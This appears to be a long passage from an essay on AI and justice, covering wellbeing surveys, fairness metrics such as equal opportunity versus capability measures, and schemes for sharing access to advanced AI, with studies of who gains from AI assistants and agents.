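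A model that scores 90 on happiness has given answers that the benchmark rates highly, but the score doesn't measure whether any user became happier. The choice of dimensions also reflects a view about how to live. People who disagree about religion will disagree about whether an assistant should lose marks on faith, and *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) uses an explicitly Christian standard.

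A benchmark could still be useful if its scores predicted users' wellbeing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to models with different scores and checking whether those given higher-scoring models have higher wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt that they would. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice, yet discussing personal problems with it improved wellbeing no more than chatting about hobbies.

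### How far to trust the answers

People use scales differently. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a cautious person might answer 5 to every statement and score 25, while a more exuberant person whose life is going equally well answers 6 and scores 30. Random assignment mostly balances these differences between the groups in a trial, but they remain when a system uses individual scores to decide whom to help. A rule that helps the worst-off first would direct help to the cautious person, who may be no worse off.

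A product can also change how people use the scale. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people among three chatbot groups and a group with no chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent no less time with other people. Their relationships may have become less rewarding, or the chatbot may have raised their standard for feeling understood. A welfarist who cares about satisfaction would count the loss in either case, but the right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Questions about specific events, such as whether a friend helped last week, could help distinguish them.

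Surveys of users also leave out other people the product affects. If the tutor replaces evenings with friends, the friends lose company too, and they may not be in the trial. Researchers can handle this by randomising whole schools or neighbourhoods and surveying non-users as well. This requires a much larger trial, because people in the same school tend to give similar answers. With 100 people per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates' answers, the trial needs about three times as many people, or roughly 18,700 per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. Even then, it will miss effects that spread across a whole country.

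Some people will say they are happy because they feel they should. The risk grows when answers have consequences, such as when an employer introduced the assistant or when users fear that low scores will make them lose a companion they are attached to. An assistant that asks the questions itself can also steer people towards a good answer. The best protection is for an independent organisation to collect answers confidentially and publish only group results. Researchers can also check answers against behaviour. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the trial, and 44% did so. Those people had rated their sadness when conversations ended at an average of 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for the others, which suggests that the ratings reflected real feelings.

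Sen objected to counting satisfaction because people tend to adapt to poor circumstances, and this problem is harder to deal with. A short trial partly avoids it, since researchers can measure people before they have adjusted and compare them with a group whose circumstances did not change. Once everyone has used a product for years, no such group may remain. A welfarist can answer that people who have truly adjusted and feel as well as before have lost no welfare. But even a perfectly accurate survey would show that Eli is satisfied after months of ghostwriting, and the city would need another measure to find out what he can no longer do.

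## Resource measures in fair machine learning

How satisfied people say they are adapts to their circumstances, which is one reason to measure something else. Fair machine learning is the study of whether algorithms treat people fairly, and its researchers usually measure what an algorithm gives to each group. Often this is the result of a decision, such as a loan, a job interview or a place on a programme of extra medical care. It can also be the quality of the algorithm's predictions. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents its method as a direct application of Rawls's theory of justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource.

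Accuracy is an odd resource because people don't always want more of it. A speech recogniser is more useful when it understands its user better. But *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) points out that a defendant is better off with a mistake if an accurate algorithm would label them likely to reoffend. Similarly, a weak college applicant would rather be admitted by mistake than correctly rejected.

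### Two metrics and what they count

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a metric that they call equal opportunity. Suppose a lender decides on applicants from two groups. Let *Y* be 1 if a person would repay and 0 otherwise, let *Ŷ* be 1 if the lender approves the loan, and let *A* be the person's group. The lender satisfies equal opportunity if

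Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 0) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 1).

The true positive rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay it. The measure is therefore a creditworthy person's chance of approval, and the rule is that this chance must be equal across groups.

Hardt and colleagues offered equal opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. A lender could meet that requirement by choosing good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other. Parity would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas equal opportunity always allows one. A lender whose credit score violates equal opportunity can usually comply without retraining, by setting a different cut-off for each group.

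Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest. Loss is a numerical penalty for a model's errors. If *R*ₖ(θ) is the average loss of group *k* under a model with parameters θ, the objective is

min over θ of max over *k* of *R*ₖ(θ).

The measure here is average loss, and the rule gives priority to the worst-off but does not use leximin's method for breaking ties. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers often call this approach minimax fair learning.

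One reason to protect the worst-off group is practical. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users, so a small group has little influence on the model. If some of its members get poor results and leave, the group contributes less data to the next version, which then serves the remaining members worse. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. One group became slightly smaller by chance, the model began to favour the other, and after 500 rounds of retraining almost nobody from the smaller group was left.

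The method works even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. It ignores every example with a loss below some cut-off η and, for the others, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds η. With a cut-off of 1, losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 count as 0, 0.25 and 4, so training concentrates on the people the model serves worst. But those people may not be a disadvantaged group, since corrupted data can also produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for decisions on loans, crime or admissions, where designers need to protect particular groups that have suffered discrimination.

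Equal opportunity, the fairness measure that requires equal true positive rates across groups, is not Rawlsian despite its name. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, explains that Rawls meant something else by equality of opportunity, and that his difference principle, which allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off, concerns how well off they are in absolute terms. If one model makes errors for 20% of people in both groups, and another makes errors for 10% of one group and 15% of the other, equality favours the first model, while giving priority to the worst-off group favours the second. This difference may explain why the experiments reviewed in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) have produced conflicting results on whether helping the worst-served group also narrows the gaps between groups.

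### A loan that buys less

Suppose a city lends $10,000 each to people who need a car to get to work. Among the applicants who would repay, 800 can drive an ordinary car and 100 use wheelchairs and need an adapted one. The adaptations cost $4,000, so each wheelchair user has $6,000 left for the car itself and has to buy an older one that breaks down more often.

| | Ordinary car | Adapted car |
|---|---|---|
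| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 100 |
| Of these, approved | 600 | 75 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| Days a month each loan gets a person to work | 20 | 12 |
| Average days per applicant who would repay | 15 | 9 |

The city satisfies equal opportunity exactly, yet wheelchair users benefit 40% less from the programme. Moving the cut-offs is a poor remedy because approving every creditworthy wheelchair user would raise their average only to 12 days, and the city would have to refuse 120 people who now get loans to bring the other group down to 12. Lending wheelchair users $14,000 would buy them an equally good car but leave them $4,000 deeper in debt. A $4,000 grant for the adaptations would bring both groups to 15 days.

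An audit of the lending decisions would not reveal any of this. Hardt and colleagues call their metric "oblivious" because it depends only on decisions, outcomes and group membership, and they prove that this hides other differences too. In one of their scenarios, a score predicts repayment from a person's group, or from a stand-in such as the languages spoken at home. In another, it predicts repayment from wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs between groups. Most people would judge the two differently, but the scenarios can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

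The metric also leaves out people who never apply. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that equality of opportunity cannot deal with stunted ambition. If half of the wheelchair users who would repay a loan don't apply because they expect to be refused, the true positive rate among those who do apply can still be 75%.

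### Lundgard's argument

Lundgard argues that the field has inherited a flaw from the theory it borrowed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People differ in what they can do with the same resources, and a measure of justice should reflect these differences.
2. Resource measures do not reflect them, because they count the means people have and not what people can achieve with those means.
3. Fairness metrics resemble resource measures. They also count means, and they express them as a single number that is easy to compare.
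4. Fairness metrics therefore miss the same differences, and the capability theorists' objection about disability applies to machine learning too.

Lundgard claims only that fairness metrics resemble Rawls's primary goods. Primary goods include liberties and the social bases of self-respect, while a fairness metric typically covers one loan or one error rate. Lundgard expects the objection to primary goods to apply more strongly to such a narrow measure, which seems right.

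Resource metrics are insensitive to people's differences because they count means, not because they are single numbers. By Lundgard's own classification, welfare can also be a single number, yet it is sensitive to those differences. A single number does make metrics easy to compare. The loan example supports the claim about means. Its true positive rates are correct and easy to compare, but they do not reflect the wheelchair users' disadvantage because a loan is only a means of getting to work.

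### Do the case studies support it?

Lundgard's first case is online job platforms, which send timed tests to promising candidates. He notes that in 2018, 19% of American adults with a disability had jobs, compared with 66% of those without one. He imagines a platform that tries to be fair by sending more tests to members of legally protected groups. If the tests do not work with screen readers, blind candidates gain little from receiving more of them.

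This is a good objection to counting tests sent, but a defender of resources can accept it. The platform could instead count tests that candidates were able to open and finish, which is just as easy to verify. The defender could also say that a test a blind candidate cannot use was never a resource for that person. Lundgard anticipates such a reply and answers that the usual capability objection would apply to whatever other resource the platform counted. That may be true, but the case does not show it. He also gives no data on how candidates fared, so the case shows one way counting can fail, but not how often it does.

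His second case is an experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues on software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained models on 366,361 tweets, mixing what they classed as African-American English and Standard-American English in different proportions. 1,000 paid online workers each copied ten tweets in one of the two varieties with a model's help, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate repeated retraining. Their method raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for Standard-American English.

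Lundgard objects that speakers of African-American English might not want this. Some might welcome software that stops flagging their words as misspelled, but others might find it insulting for a company's software to imitate speech they use partly to resist the dominant culture. The experiment can't settle the matter, because the researchers assigned workers to a variety of English without finding out which one they spoke.

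Lundgard is right that the experiment leaves this open, but that isn't evidence of harm. The case also doesn't particularly support capabilities, because a welfarist would object too if speakers disliked the suggestions, and one of the capabilities Lundgard proposes measuring here, an enjoyable user experience, is very close to satisfaction. The workers' comments are better evidence against accuracy as a measure. The workers seemed to value help with slang more than help with common words, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a slight mismatch between what they trained the model to do and what satisfied people.

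The cases show that a metric can look fair while missing what matters to people, but not that every resource measure does this or that a capability measure would do better. Lundgard does not call Rawls's theory flawed and says it may only have been misapplied. Rawls gives basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, and engineers who adopt only the difference principle skip both. He also designed the theory for the institutions of a society, not for a messaging app. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) responds that Rawls's ideas can apply more widely if those who use them justify doing so in their setting. It considers the principle of basic liberties less relevant to hiring or insurance algorithms, which would excuse omitting that principle in those settings.

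### The case for counting resources

The main argument for resource measures is that the public can check them. Lundgard attributes this argument to philosophers such as Thomas Pogge and Erin Kelly. Anyone with the city's records can count how many loans went to each group. If the city instead allocated loans by what each person could do with one, a rejected applicant could not easily check what the city had concluded about a successful applicant's health, family or employer.

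Counting resources also spares officials from ranking people's lives. Suppose the city has one loan left and two applicants who want a car, one to reach a better job and the other to visit her mother every day. The city need not decide which purpose matters more if it gives everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan. Comparing capabilities would require it to weigh work against family, or to leave the applicants unranked and choose some other way. Lundgard accepts that capability measures have several dimensions and will not always produce a complete ranking. Pogge thinks Rawls's difference principle needs a complete ranking, because otherwise nobody can say who is worst off.

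Resources don't have to be the same for everyone either. Pogge suggests that social programmes can compensate people for disability, unemployment or old age, as the $4,000 grant does in the loan example. The city can verify the cost from a garage's invoice without judging how well any particular wheelchair user lives. Rawls's defenders add that his prior principles, which guarantee equal liberties and fair opportunity, would address much of the exclusion that worries capability theorists before anyone divided income.

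This reply is convincing for disadvantages that money can offset, but much less so for others. A grant for hand controls doesn't help a wheelchair user whose only prospective employer has stairs at the entrance. As with Ben's extra tutoring, the city also had to find out what wheelchair users can do with $10,000 before it could set the grant. But it had to do this only once for the whole group, perhaps by studying a sample, and could then run the programme by counting loans and grants. That division of labour seems sensible, though it will fail people whose needs differ from those of their group.

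Fairness metrics are also harder for the public to check than the argument implies. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the city would have to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Loans are easy to count, but the true positive rate depends on that estimate, which outsiders may be unable to check. Capability theorists would accept somewhat less precise verification to get a measure of what matters, and Lundgard outlines a process in which the people affected help choose that measure.

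### Measuring what a decision is worth

Some researchers use the usual methods of fair machine learning but measure the benefit of a decision instead of the decision itself. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) defines a person's utility as the benefit or harm a decision brings them, and lets experts and stakeholders decide how to measure it. Utility here need not mean satisfaction. The city could use days of travel to work, which would be close to a capability measure. However, the framework counts only what a decision adds or takes away, so it does not give priority to people who were already badly off.

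*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) calculates the expected utility of a decision policy for each group, then has a social planner judge how that utility is distributed among them. It notes that the same decision may do less harm to people with more resources or better support networks. For the city's loans, the planner would compare 15 days with 9, whereas equal opportunity compares 75% with 75%.

The planner still needs a rule for allocating loans. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari et al., 2018) asks which algorithm people would choose if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. The simplest version of its approach judges each algorithm by the sum of everyone's benefits. If loans were limited and there were enough creditworthy applicants, this rule would give every loan to people who drive ordinary cars, because a loan gives them 20 days of travel, compared with 12 for a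 wheelchair user. Maximising the number of tasks left Ben without a lesson in the same way. Wheelchair users would do better under equal opportunity, even though it doesn't take their disadvantage into account.

Welfare analysis has also shown that ordinary fairness constraints can harm the worse-off group. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) considers a regulator who is wrong about who benefits from a loan. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants. In the first, 80 would repay and the bank approves 64 of them, or 80%. In the second, 40 would repay and it approves 36, or 90%. Leaving aside loans that go bad, if everyone benefits equally from a loan, the second group is worse off because it gets 36 loans and the first gets 64. But the second group's true positive rate is higher, so a regulator who requires equal opportunity will treat it as the favoured group. If the bank complies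 by approving 85% of good borrowers in each group, the first gets 68 loans and the second gets 34, two fewer than before.

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that bringing a classifier closer to a fairness metric can lower the welfare of every group. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes work by Liu and others which found that fairness constraints do not guarantee long-term gains for the groups they are meant to help. For instance, a loan that someone cannot repay may leave that person worse off than a refusal.

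In medicine, engineers can introduce the wrong measure when they choose what a model predicts. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites Obermeyer's finding that the cost of a patient's healthcare is an inadequate proxy for need. If two people are equally ill but one cannot get to a clinic, that person's care costs less, and a model trained on cost would direct extra care to the other. The paper recommends looking for conversion factors at every stage of a project, including the handling of missing data, because a gap in a medical record may be a sign that someone could not get care.

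Empirical work has made less progress than the theory. *Fairness for Whom?* (2018) multiplied the institution's utility by the individual's, as in the Nash product, and tested this on census income data and reoffending records. It reports a fairer distribution with no loss of accuracy. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) created 1,500 artificial job candidates, lowered some of their hiring scores based on gender, ethnicity and social class, and compared two standard models with three versions designed to help the worst-off group. Researchers can use such tests to compare rules, but they can't use artificial candidates to measure how much a job would be worth in a person's life.

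*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) comes closer to a capability measure by simulating homelessness policy. Each simulated person's resources and conversion factors, including legal and social norms, together determine what that person can do. The model includes the step from resources to capabilities that fairness metrics leave out, though its results depend on the conversion factors the modellers put in. For the car loans, the city could estimate the missing factor by asking a sample of borrowers six months later how many days they had driven to work. The census and reoffending data contain no comparable follow-up on what people gained from a decision.

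## Sharing access to advanced AI fairly

AI systems help distribute loans and medical care, but AI is also a resource itself. Companies and governments now decide who gets it, how much they get and at what price. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes using ChatGPT so heavily that he wondered whether his partner could give him tokens for Christmas. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies meter the use of a model. He calls himself middle-class, and the problem is more serious for people who cannot afford a subscription.

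### What there is to share

The simplest form of access is permission to use a model, usually through an app. Computing time, or "compute", determines how much work the model can do for someone. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run and modify the model without the developer's help. Skilled support is help from other people in working out what to ask and whether to trust the answer. People can also share in the income AI produces, which they can spend on anything.

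*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines access to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It considers whether a person can get an agent, how good the agent is, and how many the person can run at once. It also distinguishes access to a model from access to a working agent, which needs extra software and connections to outside services. If one person's agent can book a medical appointment and another's can only explain how to book one, they have different resources even if both agents use the same model.

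### Six ways to divide it

| Scheme | What is divided | Rule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | Limited use of a model | The same cap for everyone who does not pay | The developer, using money from investors and customers |
| Universal basic compute | Computing time | An equal share for each person | Undecided |
| Public research compute | Computing time | Awards to chosen projects | Mostly taxpayers |
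| National agreement | Subscriptions | One for each person who qualifies | The government, the developer or both |
| Open weights | Copies of a model | Anyone may take one | The developer pays for training, users for running it |
| Public benefit fund | Shares in an AI company | Whatever the fund decides | The company's other shareholders |

Free tiers need no public money, but the developer sets the usage cap and can lower it. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to keep offering basic agents cheaply to attract users, while charging more for better planning, greater reliability and larger numbers of agents. Most people would then have access to basic systems, but access to the most valuable uses would remain unequal.

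Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested universal basic compute on a podcast in 2024. Everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024). TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely* (2025) reports that Altman said in a 2025 essay that OpenAI was open to a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

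The effects of giving everyone an equal share of computing time depend heavily on whether people can resell it. Suppose everyone gets 100 hours a month, and an hour sells for 20 cents. A person who has no use for AI can sell the hours for $20, so the scheme works like a basic income. If better chips halve the price, that person gets only $10, while people who use their own hours lose nothing. Resale would also make AI use less equal, because people who are short of money have the most reason to sell. A ban on resale would keep use more even, but it would stop someone who needs food more than AI from selling hours to buy it. If the aim is to raise incomes, giving people money works better, so the case for equal compute has to rest on a separate argument that people should have AI in particular.

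Altman has also described selling AI on a meter, like electricity or water. According to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*, he told a conference in March 2026 that if AI is scarce, either its price will rise and it will go to rich people, or society will ration it through central decisions, which he thinks almost always go badly. He wants to "flood the market" instead. More supply would probably lower prices and help poorer users, though richer people could still buy more. Altman has a commercial interest in this approach, since his company would sell the extra supply.

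Public research compute is rationed by the kind of central decision that Altman dislikes. In the United States, for example, the National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in 2024, and researchers apply to it by describing the project they want to run. The main argument for choosing projects is that some uses of computing time can't be divided. If training a scientific model takes a million hours, giving one hour each to a million people won't produce the model. Unequal shares can benefit people who got no computing time if the researchers publish what they find.

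Open weights let everyone have the same copy of a model, but Sharp and colleagues explain that users still need computing power, engineering capacity and expertise, which richer organisations have more of. Hosted access, where the developer runs the model on its own machines, spares users the cost of hardware but lets the developer control updates and decide who may use the model. A village school with no engineers would probably do better with hosted access, whereas a hospital that must keep patients' records on its own computers may need the weights.

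Sharing the income from AI avoids these technical obstacles. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, if its stockholders approve. He cites reports that value the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, which would make the shares worth $75 billion to $100 billion. If the fund sold them and divided the money equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get a single payment of roughly $9 to $12, which is less than a month of ChatGPT Plus costs.

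### Prices and eligibility in late 2026

ChatGPT Plus, the first paid tier for most customers, cost $20 a month in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus*. It offers more advanced models and greater capacity than the free version. How affordable it is depends on a person's income. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. An owner at the 5th percentile made about $15 a month in profit, and one at the 95th percentile made about $340. A $20 subscription would cost the first owner more than their whole monthly profit and the second about 6% of theirs.

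Free versions narrow this gap. Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, and much further than earlier, more technical AI tools, because people can use it in ordinary language. The United Nations Development Programme (2025) found in its Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, that about two-thirds of the people it surveyed in countries with low or medium human development expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year. The remaining inequality is therefore increasingly in how good people's AI is and how much of it they can use.

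A few governments now arrange better access for their citizens. In May 2026 Malta began offering a year of ChatGPT Plus to everyone who completes a University of Malta course on what AI can do and how to use it responsibly. TechRadar puts the population at about 575,000, so if everyone took up the offer, the subscriptions would be worth $138 million at the ordinary price. Neither TechRadar nor Tech Times' *Malta Launches Nationwide ChatGPT Plus Program in Latest AI Education Initiative* (2026) reports what Malta is paying.

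According to Tech Times, participants register through the national digital identity system, and Maltese citizens abroad can take part. Access is therefore equal for those who can register and finish the course, which may leave out some people with the weakest digital skills. After the free year, anyone who relies on the service may have to pay $240 a year to keep it. Sharp and colleagues warn that people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend on agents most and to suffer most when a service is interrupted.

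Other agreements cover public employees. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, published in September 2026, describes a deal for American federal, state, local and tribal governments that waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. In December the company announced a statewide agreement with California, which could get residents' applications processed faster, according to *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, reports that the state made a similar deal for Claude some months earlier.

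Under these terms, governments pay the same prices but can get different amounts of AI. Suppose two towns each have 100 employees and save $1,500 a month on licences. If one town uses AI that would normally cost $10,000 a month and the other uses $1,000 worth, the usage discount saves them $5,000 and $500 respectively. Residents of either town benefit only if its officials use the tools to serve them better.

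### When one person's access endangers another

Most schemes for sharing AI assume that one person's use takes at most some computing time away from other people. This assumption fails for a system that can find and exploit software flaws, because any new user might use it to attack someone else. Developers have therefore begun to restrict some of their most capable systems. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos, and Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon.

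Equal shares can be a bad rule when a few people could use their access to do great damage. Suppose full access to an AI's cyber capabilities is worth $200 a year to an ordinary user, while an attacker who has it does $10 million of damage. Giving access to one more person then does more good than harm, on average, only if the chance that this person is an attacker is below 1 in 50,000. If checks on people's identity and work reduce that chance to 1 in a million, the expected damage falls to $10 per person and access is worth giving. A developer can defend unequal access on these grounds without claiming that the people it excludes matter less.

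In practice nobody knows these figures well, and the company that estimates them also sells the product. Checks also exclude harmless people who lack the right documents or work for an organisation the company has never heard of.

Restrictions also affect how safety is distributed. A bank with early access can repair its own systems while a small clinic waits. But the clinic might be worse off if everyone got the tool at once, because attackers would have it too and the clinic may have no staff who can use it for defence. A rule that puts the worst-off first could favour restricting the tool, depending on what the selected users do with it. Repairs to software that everyone uses would protect the clinic even without access, but if the selected users repair only their own networks, the clinic becomes an easier target than they are. OpenAI's September agreement includes a promise of more access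 for public-sector cyber defenders, including those in local and tribal governments, which should help some institutions that a list of large companies would miss.

Open weights also pose a security problem that hosted access does not. A developer can close the account of someone who misuses a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. If a system's dangers are uncertain, starting with restricted access leaves room to widen it later.

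### The same assistant, unequal gains

Even if everyone had the same AI assistant, some might gain more from it than others. *A Matter of Choice* judges AI by whether it widens what people can do, and argues that this depends on the choices people make about the technology. The number of accounts a government hands out is a poor guide to what people can do with them.

Early workplace studies were encouraging because AI helped less skilled workers most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise several of these studies in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* When a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 30–34% among novices and less skilled agents, and close to zero among the most experienced. In an experiment with 758 consultants, performance improved by about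 43% among those who had started in the lower half and 17% among those in the upper half.

The workers in each of these studies had similar jobs and had passed similar selection, so Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows gaps between people with different levels of education. They recruited 1,174 Argentine adults and asked each to read an email from an imaginary boss, analyse information about a business problem and write a reply. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among participants without the assistant, the more educated scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. The assistant raised both groups' scores and narrowed the gap to 0.14 standard deviations.

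Participants then answered further questions without the assistant. Less educated people who had used AI earlier did 0.17 SD better than similar people who had not, so they had not merely copied its answers. Among those who had used AI, the gap between the education groups grew back to 0.20 SD. People who used the assistant heavily did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the main task. Equal access narrowed the gap in what people produced more than the gap in what they could do alone.

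A gap in performance can narrow partly because the strongest performers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which randomly chosen customer-service agents received an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. The weakest performers improved most, but among the top fifth of agents, customers' ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents handled several chats at once, and using the assistant seems to have disrupted their routine. They spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly.

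The gap between workers at Alibaba narrowed because those at the bottom did better and those at the top did worse. A planner who cares only about equality would count the decline at the top as progress, but one who puts the worst-off first would not. Ni and colleagues advise against giving every worker the same tool in the same way.

In Kenya, equal access to an AI adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Otis and colleagues randomly gave about half of the business owners in their study an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message without limit on WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers tracked revenue and profit for two months. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no clear effect on average. However, the adviser made owners whose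 businesses had been performing below the median do nearly 10% worse, while the others may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, since the better performers' gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the earlier version of the study.

Unequal use doesn't explain the difference. Both groups asked similar numbers of questions about similar topics, and a model trained to guess an owner's group from the questions did no better than chance. The advice was also similar, but an average owner received almost 24 suggestions and had to decide which to follow. Weaker performers who had the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention advertising or cutting prices, which reduce profit unless they bring in enough extra sales. Stronger performers more often chose changes that suited their own business, such as an alternative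 source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the main results, so it is less certain than those results.

It would also explain why the Kenyan findings differ from those in offices. A customer-support agent works on a defined problem, so an assistant that supplies the solution can make up for inexperience. A business owner must choose which problem to work on, and an assistant that produces two dozen plausible ideas makes judgement more important. On this view, equal access narrows gaps when the task is fixed and can widen them when people must choose among many actions.

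Skill with AI may matter separately from general ability. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people study a technical subject with either AI or traditional materials. The ability to draw out, filter and check the model's answers predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were weak in these skills gained little or even did worse. Giving people maps of the main concepts reduced the spread of results. In *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a small study at an American business centre, entrepreneurs helped one another tell accurate output from merely plausible output and adapt generic text to their own customers.

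This evidence suggests that some people need support more than extra access. The weaker performers in Kenya already had unlimited messages, so a larger allowance would not have helped them. Malta's course could help people more than its subscriptions do, although a short introduction to AI may not teach them which business advice to ignore.

Newer trials should show whether the Kenyan result holds elsewhere and with better models than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered an experiment with an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* describes a similar one for unregistered businesses. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) tests a short course on generative AI and basic business practices, which bears more directly on whether support is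 the missing resource.

### When rivals have it too

Someone who uses an assistant to understand a hospital letter loses nothing when other people do the same. Other uses are positional: their value depends on having more or better AI than one's rivals.

Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for one job, and using an AI assistant doubles the weight an employer gives to an application. With no assistants, each applicant has a 10% chance. The first person to get one has an 18% chance. Once all ten have one, everyone is back at 10%, and if each pays $20, they have spent $200 without creating any more jobs. But if only nine have one, the tenth person's chance is about 5%. Spreading a positional resource may do little good overall, but the harm of being left out grows as more people get it, so equal access matters more for these uses.

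Unequal access to advanced AI clearly matters in negotiation, because one side's gain on the price is the other side's loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of the company's employees. It ran four versions of the market, and only one version's trades were carried out. In two versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

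The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by either model about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed most of the disadvantage, which Anthropic could see only by comparing prices for the same goods. This was a small pilot among colleagues trading cheap items, so the losses in a real market could be larger or smaller.

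Simulations also suggest that weaker agents can lose their users money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents lost money to sellers with stronger ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargained over supply contracts. With the weakest group of models, one side accepted a loss-making contract in 22.4% of deals. This fell to 0.6% with mid-range models and to zero with the most capable ones.

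The size of that first step is a reason to guarantee everyone a reasonably capable agent, even if some people can buy a better one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists such baseline services among the remedies others have proposed, along with credentials that would let agents deal only with agents of similar ability. It warns that the problem will not be easy to solve. A guaranteed minimum would prevent the worst bargains but not the advantage that Opus had over Haiku, and matching agents by ability would be difficult when one side is a large company that everyone has to deal with.

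Positional uses are also a reason to give people compute instead of money, and to limit resale. If tenants sell their allotments to their landlord, each gains $20, but the landlord's AI agents can then use the extra computing time to bargain over rent, and all the tenants may end up paying more. No tenant can prevent this by refusing to sell, because the landlord can buy from the others.

Changing the rules under which people compete is sometimes easier than giving them equal AI. Sharp and colleagues worry that well-resourced groups could use large numbers of agents to overwhelm public consultations. Giving every resident the same number of agents would be hard to enforce and would mostly produce more letters. A city could instead count each resident once, however many letters their agents write.

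## Writing a capability standard for an AI system

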